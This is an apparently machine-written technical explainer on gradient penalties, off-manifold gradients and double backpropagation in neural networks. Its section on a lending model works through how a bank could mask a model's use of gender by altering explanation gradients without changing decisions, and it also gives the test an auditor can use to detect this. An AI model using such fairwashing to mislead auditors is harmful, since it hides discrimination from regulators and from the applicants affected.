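# Gradient, Jacobian and curvature penalties for controlling neural networks off the data

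## What training data fix about a network's gradients, and what they leave open

Developers add gradient penalties to a neural network's training loss, the number that training minimises, to control how strongly the network's output reacts to changes in its input. Ordinary training compares the network's outputs with the right answers on a set of examples. It does not directly constrain how the output changes when the input changes slightly, and it does not constrain this at all in directions in which the examples never vary. Two networks can therefore make the same predictions on every real input and still have very different derivatives.

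Many methods for explaining a network's decisions start from those derivatives and present them as a measure of which features mattered. If the derivatives can change while the predictions stay the same, the explanation can change too. Someone checking whether a lending model uses gender may then get an answer that has little to do with the model's decisions.

The penalties differ in which derivatives they act on. Double backpropagation penalises the derivatives of the loss, and Jacobian penalties those of all the network's outputs at once. Masked gradient penalties apply only to features that annotators marked as irrelevant, and curvature penalties act on second derivatives. A related approach trains explanations to stay stable when the input changes slightly. (The literature also uses "gradient regularization" for penalties on the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights,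 which is a different subject.)

### Input gradient, Jacobian and Hessian

The input gradient is the vector of derivatives of one network output with respect to every input feature. For g = x1·x2, it is (x2, x1), which equals (5, 2) at the input (2, 5). A small increase in x1 there raises the output by five times the increase, and the same increase in x2 raises it by twice the increase.

A network with several outputs has one input gradient for each, and the Jacobian is the matrix whose rows are these gradients. If the network above had a second output, x1 − x2, its Jacobian at (2, 5) would have the rows (5, 2) and (1, −1).

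The Hessian, or curvature, is the matrix of second derivatives of one output with respect to the input, and it measures how fast the input gradient changes. For x1·x2 it has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so increasing x1 by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the second entry of the gradient. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, so its Hessian is zero inside each piece and its gradient jumps at the borders. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, avoided this by replacing ReLU with softplus, the function (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βx)), which follows ReLU closely when β is large but has a nonzero second derivative everywhere.

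For a classifier, one must also specify which quantity is differentiated. The raw class scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Attribution methods usually differentiate a logit, while the loss gradient is the derivative of the training loss with respect to the input. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) pointed out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input to every logit changes all the logit gradients but leaves the probabilities, the loss and the loss gradient unchanged. For example, if a classifier's two logits are 2 and 0 at every input, the first class always has a probability of 0.88. Adding 7·x1 to both logits leaves that probability unchanged but adds 7 to the first entry of each logit's gradient.

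*Beyond Softmax* (2025) describes the same effect in class activation maps, heatmaps that add up a network's internal feature maps with class-specific weights. Adding the same constant to one feature map's weight for every class can brighten or dim the heatmap without changing the probabilities. This freedom does not depend on where the data lie, but it affects the choice of penalty. A penalty on the loss gradient is the same with and without the constant, while a penalty on the logit gradients can favour one version of the network over the other.

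### Attributions that use gradients

An attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature a score for its importance to a prediction. The plain gradient uses the entries of the input gradient as scores. Gradient times input multiplies each entry by the value of the feature. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), starts from a reference input called the baseline, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and multiplies each averaged entry by the distance the feature has moved:

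IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂g/∂x_i (x' + t(x − x')) dt

where x is the input and x' the baseline.

The attribution methods give different results for the product x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). The plain gradient and gradient times input both give (1, 1), which adds up to 2 although the output is only 1. Sarpong and Commey (2026) show in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that integrated gradients with baseline (0, 0) gives each feature ½, and the scores add up to the change in output. With baseline (1, 0), the second feature receives the whole attribution. Their other example is g = 1 − e^(−5x), which rises from 0 to 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1. The curve is nearly flat by x = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034, so the plain gradient makes the feature look nearly irrelevant. Integrated gradients recovers the full 0.993.

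A drawback of this averaging is that the line from an all-zero baseline to a real input can pass through regions without data. Sarpong and Commey note that training leaves the gradients there unconstrained.

### The data manifold

Real inputs occupy very little of the input space. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph nearly always have similar values, so photographs lie close to the set of images in which those values are equal. The data manifold is the low-dimensional surface in input space on or near which real data are assumed to lie. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) distinguishes the manifold's intrinsic dimension d, the number of coordinates needed to describe a small patch of it, from the ambient dimension D, the number of input features. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, *Dimension-independent rates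 for structured neural density estimation* (2024) cites an estimate of 25 to 40 for d. At the common size of 224 × 224 colour pixels, D is 150,528.

The tangent space at a point on a smooth surface, or manifold, is the flat space that touches the surface there. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) uses it to split the input gradient at a data point into a tangential gradient, which lies along the manifold, and an off-manifold gradient, which is perpendicular to it. Suppose the input has two pixels that are always equal, so the data lie on the line x1 = x2. A gradient of (3, 1) then splits into a tangential part (2, 2) and an off-manifold part (1, −1). The data determine how fast the output rises when both pixels brighten together, which is 3 + 1 = 4, but not how the 4 divides between the pixels. A network that uses only the first pixel,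 with gradient (4, 0), and one that uses only the second, with gradient (0, 4), give identical outputs on every real image.

More data of the same kind would not determine how a classifier should behave off the data manifold. Srinivas and colleagues observe that even the best possible classifier, computed from full knowledge of how the data arise, is undefined there, because the probability of every class is zero or undefined.

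*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) sided with the hypothesis that images lie near a smooth, low-dimensional surface, though it called the hypothesis controversial. It cited an argument that every natural image has close neighbours reachable by small changes of contrast or brightness, while randomly drawn pixels hardly ever form a meaningful picture. Later work has mostly accepted that data are low-dimensional but doubted that they lie on a single smooth surface. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found different intrinsic dimensions for different classes of image. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reports statistical tests that reject a smooth, regular structure for the vectors that language models use to represent pieces of text. Jones and Lanners (2026), in *Computing Diffusion Geometry*, argue that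 most real data branch and vary in dimension, so they are low-dimensional but not manifolds.

The data's low dimension matters more for gradients than their smoothness. Where the data locally form a smooth patch, they don't determine the gradient in directions perpendicular to the patch. At a junction, they determine more of the gradient. For example, where three lines meet in a Y on a plane, the outputs along the branches determine the gradient in both of the plane's dimensions.

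### Two senses of "off the data"

"Off the data" can refer to the off-manifold gradient at a data point, or to what the network does at points away from the data. A network can be controlled in one sense and not at all in the other. Suppose all data lie on the line x2 = 0 and a network outputs x1.

- Add 100·x2² to the output. The gradient at every data point stays the same, with a perpendicular entry of zero, but at the point (0, 1) the output is wrong by 100.
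- Add 0.01·sin(1000·x2) instead. The output changes by at most 0.01 anywhere in the plane, but the perpendicular entry of the gradient at every data point is now 10.

The small, fast sine comes from Srinivas and Fleuret, who used it to show that two models with almost equal losses can have very different loss gradients. Using x1 in place of x2 gives a sine that greatly changes the tangential gradient at some data points but barely changes the predictions. So exact agreement on the whole manifold determines the tangential gradient, but close agreement does not, and neither does agreement on a finite set of training points.

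The methods reach different parts of this territory:

| Method | What it acts on | What it constrains off the data |
|---|---|---|
| Double backpropagation | Loss gradient at training points | Off-manifold gradient at those points |
| Jacobian penalty | Input gradients of all outputs at training points | Off-manifold gradient at those points |
| Masked gradient penalty | Gradient entries of marked features at training points | Off-manifold gradient, for marked features only |
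| Curvature penalty | Hessian at or near training points | How far the gradient can drift close to the data |
| Stability training | Explanations of slightly changed inputs | Gradients at nearby points |
| Smoothed activations | The network's units | Curvature everywhere, to a degree set by β and the weights |

Adding random noise to the training inputs also implicitly penalises the gradient. In *Staying on the Manifold*, Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) compared ordinary noise, which moves inputs in all directions, with noise that follows the data surface, and found that the second kind improved generalisation when the surface was highly curved. But noise that stays on the surface should not constrain the derivatives perpendicular to it, because it produces no inputs off the surface.

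### The theorem of Anders and colleagues

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) proved a theorem about this freedom in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. Let f be a smooth function on a d-dimensional surface S in D-dimensional space. The derivatives in the D − d perpendicular directions can be given any values at each point of S, as long as the values vary smoothly along S. There is then a smooth function F on the whole space that equals f on S and has those perpendicular derivatives there.

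The proof builds F in patches. Near any point of S one can find coordinates in which the surface is flat: the first d run along it, and the other D − d are zero on it. Writing v_I for the derivative chosen in direction I, the patch gets the function

F = f(x_1, …, x_d) + Σ v_I · x_I, with I running from d + 1 to D.

On the surface S the added terms vanish, so F equals f, and the derivative of F with respect to x_I is v_I, as required. One patch rarely covers all of S, so the proof blends the functions built on many patches, using smooth weights that add up to one everywhere. Blending introduces terms containing the derivatives of the weights. These terms cancel on S because the functions all equal f there and the derivatives of the weights add up to zero.

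For any model g and any target explanation, another model has the same output as g at every point of the data manifold, and hence the same training and test error, but has a gradient that matches the target in all directions perpendicular to the manifold. Only the d tangential entries still come from g. If every entry of the gradient and of the target lies between −0.5 and 0.5, each tangential entry differs from the target by at most 1, so the mean squared error over all D entries is at most d/D, or about 0.0003 for ImageNet with d = 40. Anders and colleagues proved the same bound for gradient times input and for one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes scores backwards through the network. The theorem does not cover integrated gradients, which also depends on gradients away from the manifold.

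The argument assumes that the data lie exactly on the surface and that the derivatives of g have some upper bound C, so that dividing by 2C brings them into the range from −0.5 to 0.5. Anders and colleagues regard this rescaling as harmless because it preserves the relative importance of the features. The theorem is about functions in general, so a network of a given size may only be able to approximate the function the theorem describes.

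The small mean squared error can be misleading because it is an average. An average of 0.0003 over 150,528 entries allows 40 entries to each be wrong by the full amount. The largest derivative also sets the scale, and most entries may be far smaller. If typical entries are around 0.01, two unrelated explanations differ by a mean squared error of about 0.0002, which is already below the bound. And if a feature varies freely in the data, independently of all the others, its derivative is tangential, so a manipulator cannot change it without changing predictions.

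### A lending model that hides its use of gender

Anders and colleagues give a credit example with such a feature. A bank uses logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The features are gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income (scaled to lie between 0 and 1). Gender has a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so the model discriminates heavily against women. The gradient explanation, which for this model is just the list of weights, shows this.

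Now the bank adds a third feature, taxes paid, at a flat rate of 0.4 × income, so 0.4 × income − taxes = 0 for every real applicant. The bank can therefore add any multiple of (0, 0.4, −1) to the weights without changing any of its decisions about real applicants. Anders and colleagues add 1,000 times this vector to the original weights (0.9, 0.1, 0), which gives (0.9, 400.1, −1000).

Under both sets of weights, a man with a scaled income of 0.5 who pays 0.2 in taxes gets a score of 0.95 and a loan probability of 0.72, while a woman with the same income and taxes gets −0.85 and 0.30. But gender's share of the total weight falls from 90 per cent under the original weights to 0.06 per cent under the new ones, so the explanation chart now appears to show a decision based on money.

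The gender weight is still 0.9. Gender varies independently of income in the data, so the bank could not change that weight and instead masked it by making the other two very large. This works even though d/D is 2/3 here, a bound that by itself guarantees the manipulator very little. An auditor can still detect the dependence on gender by switching an applicant's gender and leaving income and taxes alone. This produces another realistic applicant, and the probability falls from 0.72 to 0.30 under either set of weights.

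The two models' outputs differ greatly away from the data. If the same man had paid 0.21 in taxes instead of 0.2, the original model would still give him 0.72, but the altered one would give him about 0.0001. Anders and colleagues then manipulated image classifiers by retraining them, and proposed projecting explanations onto the tangent space as a defence.

### A toy model with one free weight

A still smaller case allows exact calculation of what each penalty does. The model is g = a·x1 + b·x2 and the target is y = x1. In the data x1 has mean 0 and variance 1, and x2 is always 0. The mean squared error is then

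E[(a·x1 + b·0 − x1)²] = (a − 1)²,

which is smallest at a = 1 for every value of b. The input gradient is (a, b) at every point. Its tangential part is (a, 0), its off-manifold part is (0, b), and the Hessian is zero. Because the model is linear, the two senses of "off the data" coincide: b is the perpendicular derivative at every data point, and it is also the error the model makes at a point one unit off the line.

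Real data usually lie near a surface rather than exactly on it. If x2 varied independently of x1 with mean 0 and a small standard deviation s, the error would become (a − 1)² + b²s², so the data would constrain b, but only weakly. With s = 0.01, a perpendicular derivative of 10, ten times the derivative along the surface, raises the error by 0.01, or 1 per cent of the variance of the target. When x2 is exactly zero, b has no effect on the error, and its final value depends on where training starts and on whatever else acts on the weights.

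## What ordinary training and weight decay do to the undetermined directions

Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of the error with respect to that weight. In the toy model the error does not depend on b, so if b starts at 0.8, it is still 0.8 when a reaches 1. Something very similar happens in the first layer of a real network.

### Why the perpendicular weights do not move

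A first-layer neuron with weight vector w computes w · x for an input x, and w affects the loss only through this product. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to w on a single example is therefore a multiple of x. A training step adds up these gradients, so it changes w by a linear combination of training inputs. If all the training inputs lie in a linear subspace, every such combination lies there too, and the part of w perpendicular to the subspace keeps its starting value however long training lasts.

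In the example of the two pixels that are always equal, every input is a multiple of (1, 1). A neuron that starts with weights (0.5, −0.1) has a part (0.2, 0.2) along the data and a part (0.3, −0.3) perpendicular to them. Training can change the first part to any multiple of (1, 1), but the second stays at (0.3, −0.3).

The argument holds whatever comes after the first layer. He, Tsai and Ward (2022), in *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space*, proved it for ReLU networks of any depth with all layers trained. They also illustrated it on the MNIST handwritten digits, using a classifier with 98.14 per cent test accuracy. They altered its first-layer weights along the direction in which the images vary least. This changed the output for a real image of a "2" only when they also moved the image in that direction.

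Training normally starts from random weights, so these perpendicular parts are random too. In a ReLU network, the input gradient at x is a weighted sum of the first-layer weight vectors of the neurons active at x (those that output more than zero). Its off-manifold part is therefore a weighted sum of random vectors that training does not change. Training determines only which of these vectors enter the sum and, in deeper networks, how much weight each gets.

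### How large the leftover gradient is

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated the size of this leftover for the network

N(x) = Σ u_i · max(0, w_i · x), with i running from 1 to m.

Here m is the number of hidden neurons and x has D entries. Each entry of w_i starts as a random draw with mean 0 and variance 1/D, a standard choice. The output weights u_i are +1/√m or −1/√m at random, and training leaves them alone. The data lie in a linear subspace with D − ℓ dimensions, so ℓ is the number of perpendicular directions. Let k be the number of neurons active at some point of the subspace. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the off-manifold gradient at that point has a length of at least

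√(kℓ / (2mD)).

The formula follows from adding variances. Each of the ℓ perpendicular entries of the gradient is a sum of k independent random terms, each with variance 1/(mD), so the expected squared length is kℓ/(mD). The length of a random vector with many entries hardly varies, and the bound allows the squared length to fall to half its expected value. The terms are independent because the perpendicular weights do not affect training or which neurons are active at a point of the subspace.

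If the starting weights have standard deviation β instead, the length is at most β·√(2kℓ/m), with the same probability. For the standard β = 1/√D, this upper bound is twice the lower bound.

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs, each made up of 3,072 numbers. Melamed and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, and found that 216 directions account for 95 per cent of the variance. Treating those 216 as the data subspace gives ℓ/D = 0.93. If half the neurons are active, the bounds are about 0.48 and 0.96. An image whose entries are around 1 in size has a length of about 55. If the network's output for that image is 3, a straight-line estimate is that moving it only 3 to 6 units in a direction outside the subspace would change its label.

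That estimate is informal, since a gradient that is steep at a point need not stay steep away from it. A second theorem by Melamed and colleagues shows that moving away from the data in a single direction perpendicular to the subspace can flip the label of many inputs at once. This theorem is much weaker in practice. Its proof needs ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²D), a condition they attribute to their technique, and with the CIFAR-10 figures that allows at most eight hidden neurons. The step guaranteed to flip the label is also long. If a quarter of the neurons are active and push against the predicted label, the step can be up to 47 times the output, which is most of the length of the image even for an output of 1. For networks of realistic size, the evidence that labels flip away from the data comes from experiments.

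### Smaller starting weights

Because the upper bound is proportional to β, smaller starting weights should shrink the off-manifold gradient without affecting the tangential one, which training sets. Melamed and colleagues tested this on three-layer networks by dividing the first layer's starting weights by various factors. After training, they picked 200 points and measured how far a standard attack had to move each one to change its label. One dataset was random points on a sphere in 28 dimensions, placed in a 784-dimensional space. The other was MNIST reduced to its 32 leading principal components.

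With smaller starting weights, unrestricted attacks and attacks restricted to directions perpendicular to the data subspace both needed larger changes. Attacks restricted to the data subspace needed about the same change as before. The experiment is good evidence for the leftover argument because it tests the two kinds of direction separately and uses a deeper network than the theorem covers.

Very small starting weights can slow training, though. He and colleagues proved this for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU. In such a network with ten layers, shrinking the product of the layers' starting weights by a factor of 100 makes their lower bound on the time needed to move away from the start about 40 times larger.

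### Weight decay

Weight decay adds (λ/2) times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. The derivative of this term with respect to a weight is λ times the weight, so at learning rate η each step multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ), on top of whatever the data contribute. For the perpendicular weights the data contribute nothing. After T steps they have shrunk by a factor of (1 − ηλ)^T, and the upper bound on the off-manifold gradient becomes

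(1 − ηλ)^T · √(2kℓ / (mD)).

With ηλ = 0.001 and 3,000 steps, the factor is 0.05. In the toy model, b falls from 0.8 to about 0.04, and the upper bound in the CIFAR-10 example falls from 0.96 to about 0.05.

Weight decay also shrinks the weights that the data do determine. With λ = 0.01, the toy model's weight a settles at 2/(2 + λ) = 0.995 instead of 1, a small error here. In ReLU networks that He and colleagues fitted to a sum of sine waves, stronger weight decay made the output vary less off the data but raised both training and test loss.

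How much of the leftover survives depends heavily on the settings. In *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation*, Kang, Richards and Sabatini (2026) trained the image classifier AlexNet on ImageNet for 50 epochs, or passes through the data. They used a weight decay of 0.0005 and a learning rate that started at 0.005 and fell tenfold every ten epochs. Their optimiser also used momentum, which in effect multiplies the learning rate by ten. By the same arithmetic, a weight that the data never touched would keep about a quarter of its starting value after such a run. Training with weight decay therefore doesn't guarantee that a network has no leftover gradient.

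### Data that only nearly lie in a subspace

The remaining 2,856 directions in the CIFAR-10 calculation hold the last 5 per cent of the variance, which the calculation treated as zero. Training on the data therefore does change the weights in those directions, but slowly. In the version of the toy model where x2 has a standard deviation of 0.01, the error contains the term 0.0001·b², which pulls b towards zero 10,000 times more weakly than the data pull a towards 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay, 3,000 steps reduce b only from 0.8 to 0.75.

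He and colleagues proved that in deep linear networks, the training time needed in a direction scales inversely with the variance of the data in that direction. In CIFAR-10, the 216 leading directions have, on average, about 250 times the variance of the remaining ones. If the linear result carries over to nonlinear networks, a network can fit the leading directions well while much of its random initialization remains in the others.

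Even with unlimited training time, a model needs enough examples. When a linear model can't fit its target exactly, chance correlations between its errors and the small perpendicular variations produce a spurious weight of order 1/(σ√N), where N is the number of examples and σ is the perpendicular standard deviation. With σ = 0.01, N has to be well above 10,000 before that weight becomes small. ReLU networks needed still more data in He and colleagues' experiments. Increasing N a hundredfold should reduce the squared variation off the data by a factor of 100 in a linear model, but at the rates they measured, the reduction in a ReLU network would be only a factor of about 5 to 8.

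### Other optimisers

The proofs assume plain gradient descent, with or without random batches. Many developers use Adam or RMSProp, which rescale the step for each weight separately, and a rescaled step need not be a combination of data points. In the lending example, taxes were always 0.4 × income, so gradient descent moves the weights on income and taxes by multiples of (1, 0.4). Sign descent, a simplified version of Adam, moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of its gradient. Its step is therefore a multiple of (1, 1), which also changes the part of the weights perpendicular to (1, 0.4).

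The perpendicular weights can then drift during training, and the evidence suggests that the result is usually worse. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (Ma, Pan and Farahmand, 2023) compared the optimisers on seven datasets. Test accuracy was similar, but networks trained with Adam or RMSProp were considerably more sensitive than those trained with SGD to noise and to small deliberate changes to the input. They were also more sensitive to changes in those input frequencies that contributed almost nothing to accuracy.

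### Deeper and convolutional networks

In a deeper network, gradient descent still leaves the first layer's perpendicular weights unchanged, but the off-manifold gradient changes because the later layers multiply those weights. Suppose the toy model has a second layer with a single weight c, so that g = c·(a·x1 + b·x2). If a and c both start at 0.5, training takes both to 1, and the perpendicular derivative c·b doubles from 0.4 to 0.8, although b stays at 0.8. If a and c both start at 2, the derivative halves from 1.6 to 0.8. For deep linear networks, He and colleagues proved more generally that training can amplify or reduce the off-manifold gradient, depending on the initial weights.

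A very small experiment suggests that both remedies still work in deeper networks. Melamed and colleagues trained all the layers of a five-layer network on seven points along a line in the plane. After ordinary training, the boundary between the classes passed close to the points. When they made the starting weights a third as large, or used weight decay, the boundary crossed the line almost at a right angle, as desired.

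Convolutional networks fit the theory less well. Their first layer applies small filters to patches of the image, so its updates are combinations of patches, not of whole images. A 5 × 5 colour patch has only 75 entries, and patches may well vary in nearly all 75 directions. Hardly any weights would then be exactly frozen.

Kang and colleagues tracked a convolutional network over 100 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 and found that its Jacobian increasingly aligned with the directions in which the data vary. They took derivatives with respect to hidden-layer activations, not pixels, and compared them with the principal components of those activations. The alignment was partial, since capturing the Jacobian took substantially more components than capturing the activations. The increase also doesn't show that the Jacobian shrank in the other directions, because the aligned share would also rise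 if training added a large learned part along the data directions and left the random part unchanged.

*The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) split pixel attributions into parts tangential and perpendicular to the data manifold, and found visible structure only in the tangential part. We would expect this if the perpendicular part is mostly noise from the random initialization, though other causes could produce the same result.

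Some of a network's sensitivity also comes from directions along the data. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found that deep image classifiers have a class boundary close to real images throughout large subspaces, but they did not separate directions along the data from those perpendicular to it. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work that also found label-flipping changes on the data manifold, which shrinking the leftover would not remove.

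### Curved data

On a curved surface, the perpendicular directions differ from point to point, and the frozen-weight argument can fail completely. Each point on a circle has one perpendicular direction, but the points together span the whole plane, so gradient descent can move every weight. The perpendicular derivative at any point then depends on both the random start and what the network learned from other parts of the circle. Melamed and colleagues did not determine when a curved surface produces the same vulnerability as a flat one.

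Some evidence suggests that the starting weights matter on curved data too. *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) compared "lazy" networks, whose hidden layers keep largely random projections of the input, with "rich" networks, whose hidden layers learn features of the task. The rich networks were more robust to general noise, but noise along the data surface affected both about equally. Melamed and colleagues' attacks showed a similar pattern.

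One can also train the perpendicular weights by adding noise to the inputs in perpendicular directions and keeping the labels unchanged. He et al. showed that this favours networks whose output stays constant as an input leaves the surface. The surface's curvature limits how much noise one can add. On a circle of radius 1, a shift of more than 1 towards the centre moves a point past the centre and closer to the opposite side, where the correct label may be different.

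## Penalising the input gradient by double backpropagation

Weight decay shrinks the off-manifold gradient indirectly, by shrinking the weights that produce it. A gradient penalty instead adds the size of the gradient itself to the training loss. Drucker and Le Cun (1991), in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, introduced such a penalty under the name double backpropagation, and they developed it in a journal article the following year. In modern notation, they minimised

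loss + (λ/2) · ‖∇ₓ loss‖²

where ∇ₓ loss is the loss gradient, ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of its entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used the squared error as the loss.

Drucker and Le Cun aimed to improve generalisation, not to produce explanations. A small change in the image of a character should hardly change a recogniser's output, and they reported that training for this property improved accuracy on characters outside the training set. The penalty is attractive for controlling gradients off the data because it treats all input directions alike, including those in which the data never vary.

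### The algorithm step by step

Gradient descent needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to every weight, and the penalty already contains a derivative. A small network illustrates the calculation. It has one input x and one hidden ReLU unit, which computes max(0, 3x + 1), and its output is twice that value. The training example is x = 1 with target 7, and the loss is half the squared error.

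1. **Forward pass.** The hidden unit gives 4 and the output is 8. The error is 1 and the loss is 0.5.
2. **Backward pass to the input.** The chain rule multiplies the error (1), the output weight (2), the slope of the ReLU (1) and the input weight (3). The loss gradient is 6. Ordinary training runs almost the same pass but stops at the first layer's weights.
3. **Squared norm.** The penalty is 6² = 36, times λ/2.
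4. **Second backward pass, to the weights.** The input weight affects the 36 in two ways. It is a factor in the product of step 2, which contributes 24 to the derivative. It also changes the output and therefore the error, which contributes another 144. The total derivative is 168.

In *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, Etmann (2019) worked out these rules for networks of any depth. He treats the forward pass and the first backward pass as a single network of twice the original depth. The second backward pass goes through the gradient calculation first, then through the original layers.

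He also counted how many times each method applies a layer's weights, which is usually the slowest part of the computation. For a network with L layers, an ordinary training step needs 2L − 1 applications and double backpropagation needs 4L − 1, or 99 and 199 for 50 layers. A penalty on an output gradient generally needs 5L − 2, or 248 for 50 layers, because it cannot reuse the backward pass already run for the loss.

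*Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) reports that training with the penalty took slightly more than twice as long per batch as training without it. On a larger image model, *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports 1.85 seconds per batch with the penalty and 0.75 seconds without it.

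Double backpropagation also uses more memory, because the second backward pass needs the intermediate values of both the forward pass and the first backward pass. A straightforward implementation stores roughly twice as many values as ordinary backpropagation. *DReS* (2025), which proposes a way to smooth networks without derivative penalties, gives the extra time and memory as a reason to avoid such penalties.

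### ReLU networks and their biases

If the penalty in the tiny network applies to the output gradient instead of the loss gradient, the gradient being penalised is 2 × 3 = 6 for any value of the bias (the constant 1 inside the hidden unit) that keeps the unit active. Changing the bias within that range shifts the output without changing its slope, so the derivative of the penalty with respect to the bias is zero. Etmann proved that this holds for every bias in a ReLU network of any depth when the penalty acts on the gradients of logits. This shortens the second backward pass and brings the amount of computation back down to 4L − 1.

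The biases help determine where each ReLU unit switches on, and so where the borders between the network's linear pieces lie. A penalty on the output gradient can flatten the piece that contains a training point, but it gives no signal to move a nearby border away. For example, the function max(0, 100x − 1) has zero gradient at a training point x = 0, so the penalty is zero and doesn't change any weight, even though the output reaches 9 at x = 0.1.

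A loss-gradient penalty does affect the biases, because the loss gradient depends on the error. In the tiny network, raising the bias raises the output, which increases the error and therefore the loss gradient. The derivative of the squared norm with respect to the bias is 144. This derivative falls to zero once the network fits its target.

The same reasoning applies to penalties on internal layers. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) penalises how strongly a model's output depends on a chosen concept in its internal activations. Its test cases include language models of up to 32 billion parameters. If the layers after those activations form a ReLU network and the penalty acts on the gradient of a logit, small changes in the activations leave the gradient unchanged, so the penalty trains only the later layers.

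The gradient penalty for a ReLU network also jumps whenever a unit switches on or off at a training point. Etmann found that this matters little in practice because averaging over a batch smooths out the jumps.

### Loss gradient or output gradient

Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class k is p_k − y_k, where p_k is the predicted probability and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A lemma in *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for robustness, contains the short proof. By the chain rule, the loss gradient is

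∇ₓ loss = Σ (p_k − y_k) · ∇ₓ z_k, with k running over the classes,

where z_k is the logit of class k. As the model becomes confident and correct, every factor p_k − y_k goes to zero, and the loss gradient vanishes however steep the logits are.

When a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the loss gradient is −0.01 times the gradient of the difference between the two logits. If the gradient of the logit difference has norm 10, the loss gradient has norm 0.1. The penalty on its squared norm is then 10,000 times smaller than the same penalty on the gradient of the logit difference.

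Training can even reduce the loss gradient by making the logits steeper. Doubling both logits in this example doubles the gradient of their difference to 20. It also raises the probability to about 0.9999, so the norm of the loss gradient falls from 0.1 to 0.002.

Ross and Doshi-Velez also tried replacing the correct label with equal labels for all classes, which penalises any change in the model's certainty. The table gives the norms for the two-class model when the logit difference has a gradient of norm 10 and the correct class has probability p.

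| Gradient of | p = 0.99 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.1 | 5 | 9.9 |
| Probability of the correct class | 0.099 | 2.5 | 0.099 |
| Cross-entropy with equal labels | 4.9 | 0 | 4.9 |

The loss-gradient penalty acts mainly on examples that the model gets wrong or is unsure about, whereas the equal-labels version acts on confident predictions and ignores undecided ones. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that the loss-gradient version gave slightly better accuracy under attack but was sometimes more sensitive to λ, and that the equal-labels version sometimes destabilised training. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) penalises the gradient of the summed log-probabilities on features that annotators marked as irrelevant. This gradient is the equal-labels gradient up to a constant factor,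 and marking every feature as irrelevant penalises the whole gradient.

The toy model from the first section shows what the choice means for directions without data. Its output is a·x1 + b·x2, the target is x1, and x2 is always 0 in the data. With half the squared error as the loss, the average loss is ½(a − 1)². The loss gradient at a data point is the error times (a, b), so the average penalty is

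(λ/2) · (a − 1)² · (a² + b²).

At a = 1 this is zero for every b, so the minimum does not determine b. The penalty shrinks b a little while a is approaching 1. With λ = 0.1, small training steps and starting values of a = 0 and b = 0.8, b falls to about 0.76 and then stops.

A penalty on the output gradient gives a different result. The objective becomes

½(a − 1)² + (λ/2)(a² + b²),

which has its minimum at b = 0 and a = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, a is 0.909. The penalty fixes the undetermined weight, but it also makes every prediction about 9 per cent too small. In this linear model the gradient consists of the weights, so the penalty is the same as weight decay. In a network with several layers the two differ, because large weights in one layer can go with a small gradient if other layers offset them.

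Label noise gives the loss-gradient penalty some of this effect. If the targets contain random noise with variance σ² that the model can't fit, the average squared error never falls below σ². The penalty then acts on b like an output-gradient penalty of strength λσ². With λ = 0.1 and σ = 0.1, this strength is only 0.001, so b still goes to zero, but 100 times more slowly than under an output-gradient penalty of strength λ. If a large network memorises its noisy training labels, this effect disappears.

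Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, switched to output gradients for this reason. They penalised the sum of the absolute values of the outputs' derivatives, and tested three networks on the MNIST digits with the fast gradient sign method. This attack uses the sign of the loss gradient at each pixel to move that pixel in the direction that raises the loss, by a fixed amount (here 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1). Raising λ from 0.1 to 50 increased accuracy under attack from 23 to 45 per cent in one convolutional network, but only from 3 to 6 per cent in another. Accuracy on unaltered digits hardly changed. Seck and colleagues concluded that the penalty helps but does not make a network robust by itself.

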